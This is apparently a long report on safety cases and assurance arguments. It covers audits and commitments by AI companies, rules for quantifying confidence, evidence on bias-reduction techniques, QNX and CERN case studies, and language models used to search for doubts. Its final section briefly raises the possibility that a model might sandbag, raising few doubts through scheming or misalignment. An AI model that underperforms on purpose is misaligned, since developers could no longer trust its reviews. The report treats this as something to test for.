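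A company may also choose not to have a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so, and thought it should at least request one next time.

A customer that builds a product around an AI model needs to know how far it can rely on the model. In their study of the fictional robotics company, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that frontier developers do not supply safety cases for their models as components, which leaves the customer with no argument to check.

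### What have companies and governments promised?

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews give someone a chance to test the argument before a decision. How much the reviews achieve will depend on who the reviewers are, what they may see and whether they can stop the model from moving on.

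In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In December, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

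Illinois has gone further by legally requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Stated this broadly, none of the three commitments requires a check of the argument itself. An auditor could monitor a model's safety by looking at test scores and incident reports, or audit a developer by confirming that it followed its own procedures. In either case, the auditor could miss that a survey's lowest answer option covered everything up to 50 per cent, or that a central premise was false. A company or regulator could close this gap by requiring auditors to give separate verdicts on the reasoning, the evidence and the conclusion, as METR already does.

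## How much confidence does a well-built argument justify?

An auditor who accepts every premise and reasoning step in a safety case has judged it sound, meaning that the argument establishes its top claim. This is a yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't show whether the auditor accepted some premises without hesitation and others only barely. An executive who has to approve the system may reasonably ask how sure the auditor is.

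### Why decision-makers want a figure

Barrett and colleagues think putting a number on confidence could help developers see which doubts matter most and decide when they have done enough work. It could also help people choose how much work to demand for less dangerous systems. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and 69, 62 and 26 for the three levels below. In slides for a talk, Rushby (2017) argues that if the full set makes a compelling case, the shorter sets must make weaker ones, and engineers need some idea of how much weaker.

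Statements of confidence can mislead whether they use words or numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when people understood "fair chance" differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious worries about how its seals would behave in the cold.

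### A probability inside a claim and confidence in the claim

The probability in the claim "this lift will seriously injure someone less than once in a thousand years" describes the lift. If an inspector is 95 per cent confident that the claim is true, that figure describes how far she trusts the argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of figure internal and the second external.

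Developers can make a safety claim weaker so that it is easier to be confident in. Barrett and colleagues, for example, compare the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above some amount is below some limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that combines the two figures into one estimate of risk:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

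Here *P* is confidence in the argument. Suppose the lift injures someone once in 1,000 years if the argument is right and once in 20 years if it is wrong. With 95 per cent confidence, the overall risk is about one injury in 290 years, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the lift never injured anyone when the argument was right, the risk would still be one injury in 400 years. Keeping the original design but raising confidence to 99 per cent would reduce the risk to about one injury in 670 years.

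### Multiplying confidence and adding up doubts

To calculate external confidence, assessors assign a probability to each item at the bottom of the argument and work upwards. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules for this. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each subclaim:

confidence in parent claim = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

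doubt in parent claim = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ, up to a maximum of 1

The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives the lowest confidence that the figures allow, whether or not they are.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their argument that a company can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Their illustrative figures were 48 per cent confidence in detection, 81 per cent in revising the safety case on time and 56 per cent in the shutdown. Multiplying these gives about 22 per cent. The other rule adds up the doubts, which total 115 per cent, and so gives a confidence of zero. The zero means that the failures, if they never coincided, could together account for every possible outcome, not that the company is certain to miss its deadline.

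Barrett and colleagues also asked how confident one must be in each part of a small, seven-part fragment of the safety case to be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment. Under either rule, the answer is about 99.3 per cent. By the same arithmetic, an argument with a hundred parts would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find such confidence very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, though they note that other argument structures might do better.

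### Deleting part of the argument raises the figure

If the developers remove the subclaim about detection, the product rule gives 0.81 × 0.56, or 45 per cent, and the sum of doubts gives 37 per cent instead of zero. Confidence rises because the company no longer claims that it would notice an attack.

The rules calculate the chance that every listed subclaim is true, so removing a subclaim can raise that chance. A reviewer should reject the shortened argument because its conclusion no longer follows, but she couldn't tell this from the calculation.

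According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had already warned that the absolute figures mean little and are useful only for comparisons. But comparisons are also unsafe, because developers who leave out a necessary condition will get a higher figure than developers who state it.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They observed that confidence in the top claim always comes out very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. They still think a low result can be a useful prompt to investigate.

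### A rule for each kind of reasoning

Their new method starts from all the ways things might turn out, given what the assessor knows. The possibilities in which a claim is false are the concerns about it, and confidence in the claim is the total probability of the rest. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns. To combine subclaims, the assessor has to decide how the concerns they eliminate are related:

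- Diverse subclaims offer different kinds of support for the same claim. For example, both tests and static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, can show that software has no unreachable code. A concern remains only if both miss it, so the doubts multiply.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. The assessor takes an average, giving more weight to the parts that carry more risk.
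- A contained subclaim eliminates only concerns that another subclaim already eliminates. It adds nothing, so the assessor uses the highest confidence among the subclaims. This is also a cautious choice when nobody can show that diverse subclaims are independent.
- Cumulative subclaims build on one another, as in the seven-day argument. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each one, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

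The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. Leaving that last step out, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules for three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts (old) | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| Product (old) | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
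| Partitioned | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
| Contained | highest of the three | 90% |
| Diverse | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

In the cumulative row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

The remaining doubt ranges from 45 per cent down to 0.3 per cent, a factor of 150, so the choice of rule can matter far more than the precision of the estimates. For the seven-day argument, the cumulative rule gives the same 22 per cent confidence as the old product. Bloomfield and Rushby now regard that answer as exact because the later estimates already assume that the earlier stages succeeded. Treating the three subclaims as diverse would give 96 per cent. That would be a mistake, since shutting a system down is no substitute for noticing the attack, but the assessor has to understand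 the argument to see this. Under the cumulative rule, deleting the detection subclaim would still raise the figure.

### Two problems with the new rules

The average for partitioned subclaims can overstate confidence in the developers' claim. A lift, for example, is safe only if it copes with every hazard it meets. If the three subclaims in the table concern three hazards, the chance that all three are under control cannot exceed 80 per cent, the figure for the weakest subclaim. The average, 86.5 per cent, may still be useful to a decision-maker, because it is the chance that the system would cope with a single hazardous event, with each kind of event weighted by its probability.

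The rule for side-claims can bring back the problem with deletion. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95 per cent confident from tests that a program has no unreachable code, and 90 per cent confident from static analysis. Multiplying the two doubts gives 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence. Multiplying that by the engineers' 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim, that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, gives 89.5 per cent, which is lower than their confidence from the tests alone.

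They take this to show that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But the tests alone gave 95 per cent, so the engineers could raise the figure by leaving out the static analysis. Favourable evidence from a second method should not reduce confidence. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the engineers can still rely on the tests, and allowing for that gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent.

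### When the subclaims depend on one another

For subclaims that depend on one another in ways none of these rules describes, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which judgements depend on which others. Software uses the diagram to calculate how a change in one probability affects the rest.

Their example is a program that has passed its tests. The tests are only as reliable as the oracle that judges their results, and the oracle depends on the specification. With invented probabilities, the network gives 99.5 per cent confidence that the program is correct. But those probabilities imply that the engineers were already 98.5 per cent confident before the tests, and that an incorrect program would pass 33 per cent of the time. The main weakness is the oracle. If the engineers test only programs whose specification scores well for testability, an incorrect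 program's chance of passing falls to 13 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such what-if exercises matter more than the values themselves. A program cannot draw the network from the safety case, because the case does not record these dependencies and a person has to work them out.

### Graydon and Holloway's test of 12 proposals

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 earlier methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used theories of evidence that represent disbelief or uncertainty separately from belief, and one used a weighted average. The two NASA researchers tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and settings where they could, so that the results could not be blamed on misuse.

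They found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to change. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all of the methods can give implausible results, which is more than the study showed.

In one example, a system had 21 hazards and the method scored the sufficiency of the safety argument at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they then counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

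Another method calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that the list of hazards was complete. With 85 per cent confidence in the list, it gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. The method would still have rated the system as probably safe for someone who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete.

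A third method used a questionnaire to assess the hazard log, with questions such as whether somebody independent had checked the log and whether there was information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with long records of incompetence, one writing the log and the other checking it. Those records count as information about competence, so the log could still earn a very high rating.

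Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods worked. One team had tested its method on 31 master's students, but used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had little basis for knowing this. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results and whether systems given low confidence have more accidents. Similar results alone would not be enough, since a method that always gave the answer "medium" would pass that test.

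### Does checking soundness first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures arise because the methods calculate confidence without first establishing that the argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, assessors must settle every defeater and accept every subclaim as true before they calculate confidence. They would stop if there was strong evidence that one hazard was out of control, or if the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete also makes the result fall by a sensible amount when the list is in doubt. With 90 per cent confidence in the other subclaims, 85 per cent confidence in the list gives 76.5 per cent overall, and 99.9 per cent gives 89.9 per cent.

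This answers the extreme examples, but many subclaims will be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a minimum confidence for accepting one. Under their rule, the seven-day calculation should not have gone ahead, because nobody could accept a detection subclaim that is more likely to be false than true. But a subclaim at 70 per cent might be accepted, and averaging it equally with 19 others at 95 per cent would lower the result only from 95 to about 94 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assigning probabilities can reveal such weak subclaims, and it can if assessors look at the individual figures as well as the total.

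Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case in which two subclaims, held with 95 and 50 per cent confidence, average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this contrived and argue that if someone divided a set of tests into ten, each part would justify less confidence than the whole.

That may be true of tests, but it isn't true of hazards, because anyone who is 95 per cent confident that ten hazards are all under control must be at least 95 per cent confident about each of them. A better answer is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten smaller ones, which keeps the result at 72.5 per cent. The error comes from giving every subclaim equal weight. Graydon and Holloway found equal weights in all the published examples of arguments over hazards that they examined.

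### What practitioners rely on

Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees generally preferred qualitative methods. According to Barrett and colleagues, only one spoke positively of quantitative methods. This person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could provide useful estimates for them.

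The practitioners interviewed most often gained confidence through peer review, by raising and answering defeaters, and by comparing the safety case with checklists. Their concerns about confidence methods included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective inputs, hard-to-interpret results, and whether the methods could be trusted. The interviews show what practitioners prefer, but not whether peer review is more accurate than calculation for assessing safety cases.

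Some researchers have tried to meet these concerns by changing how people express confidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. An assessor with no evidence and one with plenty of evidence on both sides might each choose 50 per cent, but in subjective logic the first would record much more uncertainty. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) lets assessors use phrases such as "very high belief" and defines how these combine through the argument. Assessors then don't have to imply that they can tell 91 per cent from 92, though two experts may still mean different things by "very high".

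Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number for confidence doesn't show how someone chose it. They treat a claim as true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict or the developers can control the claim as an assumption, and as uncertain otherwise. Evidence counts as strong only if it points consistently one way after a search for counter-evidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy.

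Hafver and colleagues illustrate the method with software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The software finds cracks as well as experts do from the same photographs, but experts might find more by inspecting the structure in person. That one unresolved doubt makes the top claim uncertain, whereas an average might have hidden it. They have not tried the method on real safety cases, and it doesn't help someone choose between two uncertain arguments.

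### What the process adds

In slides for a panel talk by Bloomfield, NCC Group (2024) says the probabilities are for exploring assessments and trade-offs, not for delivering a verdict. The evaluator judges the system in a written statement, based on the safety case and other relevant documents. Murugesan and colleagues similarly hold that no single measurement can capture confidence. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce their own figures, but thought that doing so could improve a safety case.

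A safety case may improve while its confidence figure falls, as in the seven-day argument. Multiplying the confidence in its three subclaims gives 21.8 per cent. Suppose the developers add a side-claim that no weekend will delay the handover between stages. If they are 90 per cent confident in it, the product falls to 19.6 per cent. If they then put staff on duty at weekends and become 99 per cent confident, the product rises to 21.6 per cent. That is still slightly lower than the original figure, although the company could now shut the system down more reliably.

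In this example, the original figure was too high because it left out the risk of a weekend delay. Readers could not have discovered this from the figure. They would have needed to know who had searched the argument for gaps and how thoroughly.

To judge how much confidence to take from a review that finds no serious flaws, a reader needs evidence of how often reviewers find such flaws when they exist. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a safety case contains a serious flaw, and reviewers then search it and find none. If such reviewers would find a serious flaw 70 per cent of the time, the chance that one remains falls to about 7 per cent. If they would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. The developers' calculated confidence could be the same in both cases.

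## What evidence is there that these procedures reduce bias and catch errors?

Researchers have hardly begun to measure how often reviewers of safety cases find the serious flaws in them. The nearest figures come from software inspection, in which engineers read a design or program looking for defects. In an experiment with 18 practitioners, teams using one reading method found 58 per cent of the defects on average. In another, students working alone found about 70 per cent, whether they used that method or a checklist. Researchers can calculate such percentages only if they know how many defects there are, and nobody knows how many flaws a real safety case contains.

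A procedure might also make the authors less biased or the system safer, as well as finding flaws, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. A team could hold a pre-mortem, list 30 doubts and remain as sure as before that its lift is safe. An outsider could find a serious flaw that the company then ignores. An unbiased author could still miss a hazard she has never heard of.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

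Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they have no obvious reason to disparage it. The main earlier investigation relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

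A fair test would compare safety cases with other uses of the same money and engineering time, such as more brake testing. Habli and colleagues think a safety case almost certainly has some effect on a project, if only by using up its budget, so a study that only detected an effect would not be much use. They want researchers to set out rival accounts of how safety cases work, including unfavourable ones, and look for observations that would distinguish between them.

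They also explain why such studies are rare. A controlled trial would require a company to assure the same system twice, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for that. Companies seldom publish their safety cases or share their data. Accidents are also a poor measure because they are infrequent. If safety cases cut a machine's accident rate from one in 10,000 years of operation to one in 20,000, researchers could expect about five accidents in 100,000 machine-years with safety cases and ten in 100,000 without. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

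Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence that they work. This lack of evidence does not show that safety cases fail, but it leaves researchers to study smaller effects, such as whether a procedure changes what people write or how many problems they notice.

### Does the notation change the argument?

Hobbs, a safety engineer at BlackBerry QNX, ran an experiment to find out whether the notation people use for a safety case influences the structure of the argument. It might, because a writer using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) starts with the claim that the system is safe and draws the support beneath it. Diemert and colleagues also believe that people are less likely to question claims in traditional notations because these do not emphasise doubt.

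Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cites his experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. An effect on the structure of an argument would not by itself show which notation helps people catch more errors. That would also require counting what each group left out.

A notation built around doubts gives people new symbols and also prompts them to look for problems. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving another group the ordinary notation and an instruction to look for problems. Hawkins would presumably expect that group to do just as well as the one using the new notation, since he argues that developers can improve their safety cases substantially without new notations or tools.

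In an interview, Embedded's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Hobbs describes a simple demonstration of the bias. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to discover the rule for the next number by making guesses. They try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three work and announce that the rule is even numbers. The actual rule is only that each number must be larger than the last, so they cannot discover their mistake while they keep guessing the next even number. Eventually somebody tries 137 out of awkwardness and learns that it works too.

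In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, however, someone who had taught logical reasoning for decades could not really recall confirmation bias having a systematic influence on how trained students assessed arguments. This observation and Hobbs's may both be right. Hobbs's audience had to decide which evidence to look for, whereas a logic student judges an argument that someone else has already written down. Neither group had anything to gain from a particular answer, unlike a developer who wants approval.

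Other controlled studies are only loosely related to safety cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) asked 16 students to work out what safety standards require, using either diagrams or the original text. The students did 17 per cent better on average with diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also tested only how well students understood a standard, which is easier than finding a gap in an argument.

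Inventors of new methods usually test something other than whether the methods reduce bias or catch errors. Diemert, for example, did a case study with his language for expressing confidence. He also checked whether its results were stable, how sensitive they were to changes and whether it could handle large arguments. These properties are useful, but a method could have all of them and still give a bad argument a high rating.

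### Experiments on the borrowed techniques

Psychologists have tested several of the techniques that safety teams borrow, mostly on people with less expertise and less at stake. The technique with the best result is considering the opposite. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find more fault with the study they disagree with and become more convinced of their original view.

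Asking the students to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had produced the opposite results. *A Classroom Intervention to Reduce Confirmation Bias* similarly reports that describing cognitive bias to science students is not enough to improve their critical thinking. Showing a safety team a slide that warns about bias is therefore unlikely to help much.

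An engineer can easily apply the question about opposite results to a lift's brake test. Before accepting a successful test, she can ask whether she would have accepted the same test, with the same unlabelled weights, if the brake had failed. This might stop her from applying a lower standard to favourable results. It would not help her think of fire as a hazard, because the technique applies only to evidence she already has.

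Pre-mortems are meant to reduce overconfidence. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who imagined that the plan had failed and explained why lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. This is an improvement if they had been too confident, but a pre-mortem that lowered confidence in good and bad plans equally would not help anyone choose between them.

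Advocates of pre-mortems often say that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. The usual source is *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989). In its experiments, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated the outcome as certain, but the researchers did not establish that the extra reasons were correct. A longer list of possible failures is still useful to a safety team, provided somebody investigates them.

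The evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared groups of business students working on the same problem. Groups that used a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate.

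An internal challenger or counter-case writer who privately thinks the system is fine may therefore be less useful than a colleague who has long been worried about it. Before choosing challengers, a company can find out who already has doubts, since it cannot order people to have them.

The analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique for intelligence analysts, has the least encouraging results. An analyst lists several explanations, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis.

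*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not, on a task for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. They found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it may have increased inconsistency and error. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps. Eliminative argumentation also works by ruling things out, but people using it must investigate each doubt, not just score evidence they already have, so these results may not apply to it. They do show that a procedure intended to reduce bias can fall short when professionals use it.

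A written procedure may even make bias worse. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) examines five crews of licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulations that their procedures did not fully cover. The operators showed confirmation bias, and the existence and design of the procedures amplified it. The sample was small and the paper reanalysed data from a different study, but a safety team filling in a form could make a similar mistake if it looks only for problems that fit the form.

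### What QNX found after six approved safety cases

Company reports describe real systems and people working to real deadlines, but they usually have no comparison group. BlackBerry QNX wrote six safety cases for its operating system, one in 2010 and one each year from 2012 to 2016, and auditors accepted all of them. For each case, it drew the argument in GSN for the auditors and built a Bayesian belief network to convince its own engineers.

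For its 2018 certification, the company switched to eliminative argumentation, and Hobbs reports that this uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed the trivial ones at once. Others needed changes that would take longer, so it sent 13 requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland, each with a plan for correcting the problem.

In one example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether they did this. The programmers said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. In 2018 the team instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when the results had not been published. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, they did not always publish results for the revised version. This had bothered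 them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

The team found another problem by questioning a document that tells customers about bugs affecting safety. Customers did receive the document, but not always on schedule. The team also questioned whether deliberately injected faults resembled the random errors that occur in the field. It could not fully resolve that doubt, so the company began making the tests more realistic.

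Hobbs says that audits could have found all the problems he describes, but had not. He attributes much of the difference to the wording of the questions. Engineers could keep a worry to themselves when answering a yes-or-no question, but being asked for an exception gave them permission to mention it. He calls this a positive use of confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is. If he is right, the method did not reduce the engineers' bias but turned it towards finding problems.

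The report is good evidence that an approved safety case can contain many undiscovered problems, but it is weaker evidence about how many of the discoveries were due to the method. Some of the problems may have arisen since 2016, and a seventh team might have found others by asking the old questions more persistently. If an ordinary safety case in 2018 would have found 15 of the 20 problems, for example, only five of the discoveries were due to the method. QNX would have needed a second team, working separately in the old way, to measure how much the method contributed.

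Hobbs also believes the result was a safer product. Fixing real problems makes that plausible, but he does not compare failures before and after the change. The count of 20 also does not show how many problems the new method missed.

### A particle accelerator and a missile system

Eliminative argumentation produced a very different result at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The beam in its Large Hadron Collider carries as much energy as a moving aircraft carrier in a width of less than a millimetre, so a stray beam could wreck the machine. A protection system monitors the beam and dumps it safely when something goes wrong. CERN spent ten years and an estimated $200 million developing the system to protect equipment worth $4.75 billion.

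In *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) describe an argument about the LHC's machine protection system. The argument has more than 500 nodes in roughly 100 branches. Their consultancy, Critical Systems Labs, wrote it with university researchers and consulted CERN's experts. The work revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it exposed gaps in the public documentation and drew attention to dependencies between subsystems, which particularly interested the CERN experts. The team also identified 21 things worth tracking, such as how often control-room staff report a failed detector.

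There may have been few serious flaws left to find, because the system had been in use for nearly 15 years and the same consultancy had reviewed its critical parts between 2009 and 2011. But the team would have reported the same result if the method had missed a vulnerability. Interpreting the result requires knowing how likely the team was to notice a vulnerability in such a system, and a single project is not enough to estimate that.

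In the missile defence review that Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers discovered that the system could launch a missile inadvertently. This was clearly an important finding. However, people are more likely to retell stories of reviews that found such dangers than of reviews that found nothing, so these stories cannot show how often outside reviews succeed.

They also cannot show why a review succeeded. A participant credited the outsiders' different mindset, but outsiders may also have different expertise, a different method or more time. Comparing them with an insider team that used the same method for the same number of days would help to separate these explanations. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case also lacked such a comparison.

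### A catalogue of doubts

Reviewers might do better with a list of the kinds of doubt, called defeaters, that have undermined other safety cases. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) set out to write one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched 20 years of research and often found parts of safety cases with no mention of defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own arguments about drones.

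They sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories. For logical fallacies, they adopted Greenwell and colleagues' list. Contextual defeaters concern conditions during use, such as a pilot misjudging the length of a flight or wind draining the battery faster than expected. Defeaters about the validity of evidence include a maximum wind speed based on tests without turbulence, and a weather model whose training data left out winds around tall buildings.

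These categories could help a reviewer notice that she has examined the battery but not the person flying the drone. Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on their own new safety case for a system that decides whether a drone may fly. They did not test whether reviewers find more flaws with the taxonomy than without it.

The sample also has survivorship bias, because published defeaters are doubts that somebody noticed and wrote down. The most dangerous ones may be those that nobody noticed, and a catalogue of doubts already found could draw attention away from them. Gohar and colleagues recognise that relying on existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns. In their later work on Defeater Cards, in June 2026, they still described the way people find and document defeaters as largely ad hoc.

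### Language models that search for doubts

A language model can suggest 50 doubts in a minute and has no career incentive to get a safety case approved. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) provided the first measurements of how well this works, using GPT-3.5, a model now many generations out of date. The test covered 61 claims from the CERN argument and six from a safety case for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already raised 103 doubts about the first set and 20 about the second. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system, and asked it for every doubt it could find.

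Two researchers then compared the model's answers with the human ones. In both safety cases, the model fully matched more than half of the doubts and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14 per cent. When the researchers asked the model for more doubts about the battery, they accepted five new ones as reasonable. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference. The model gave the example of attacking birds, which are a real and common danger.

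These figures measure how far the model agreed with human analysts, not how many flaws it could find. The test was based on doubts that people had already raised, so it could not count doubts they had missed, which would help a team most. The researchers also mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including doubts about budgets, but do not report how many a reader had to sort through. That number matters because five good ideas might not be worth the time if a reader had to find them among 500.

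Some of the 17 misses required knowledge of the system that GPT-3.5 did not have. Others required questioning an assumption in the claim. For example, one CERN claim was about detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. Human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 accepted the signal and looked for other problems. Developers are also likely to overlook assumptions they wrote into a claim, so the model was weakest at finding the problems they most needed help with.

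By March 2025, Bloomfield had asked newer models, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro, to extract the claims from a project report and find defeaters, as he describes in slides for a talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025). Their responses included many of the same concerns, such as missing links between documents. Gemini's covered more about the safety case itself and ChatGPT's more about tools that give people false confidence, so using both gave him something like a second opinion.

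The models found the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the defeater itself. A warning that "the model may be too abstract" is of limited use, because an engineer may agree with it and never realise that the model leaves out timing.

Bloomfield also used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defeaters there were, as the capture-recapture method does for hazards. Lists of about 40 suggested a total of around 70. He calls the figure speculative and not meaningful. It depends on whether a general doubt and a specific one count as a match. Models trained on much of the same text will also tend to miss the same things, which would make the estimate too low.

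Engineers who write a safety case may share the models' blind spots, because the models were trained on many of the same standards and papers the engineers have read. If nobody has written about a certain kind of failure, neither the engineers nor the models can easily identify it. Giving a model the incident reports, maintenance records and complaints for the actual system might help more than adding a second model with the same general knowledge.

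Models can also introduce errors. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and back into English. In 36 of them, about 13 per cent, the meaning changed or was partly lost. One translation dropped "internal and external" from a mention of conditions. Comparing the two English versions exposed many such losses. But if the first translation misrepresented a claim, the translation back could preserve the mistake, and the comparison would not always reveal it.

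Bloomfield worries more about how the models affect the people using them. Long, articulate lists of doubts can obscure the important ones, and he found the exercise "somewhat addictive" and capable of displacing his own thinking. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better. A team that had a machine write its safety case could lose that benefit and understand its own lift less well, even if the machine helped it list more defeaters.

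Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these tests, so the older models' misses are a poor guide to what a current model would overlook. But a more capable model may not use its full ability on this kind of work. Bloomfield lists scheming and misalignment among the things that make AI harder to rely on than earlier kinds of automation. If a model raises only a few doubts about an argument, the developer cannot tell from the list whether the argument is strong or the model made little effort.

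Researchers could help answer this question by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many a model detects. They could also give the same case to human reviewers with and without the model's help, and record how many flaws each group finds, how many false alarms it raises and how long it takes. The results would cover only the kinds of flaw the researchers thought to plant.
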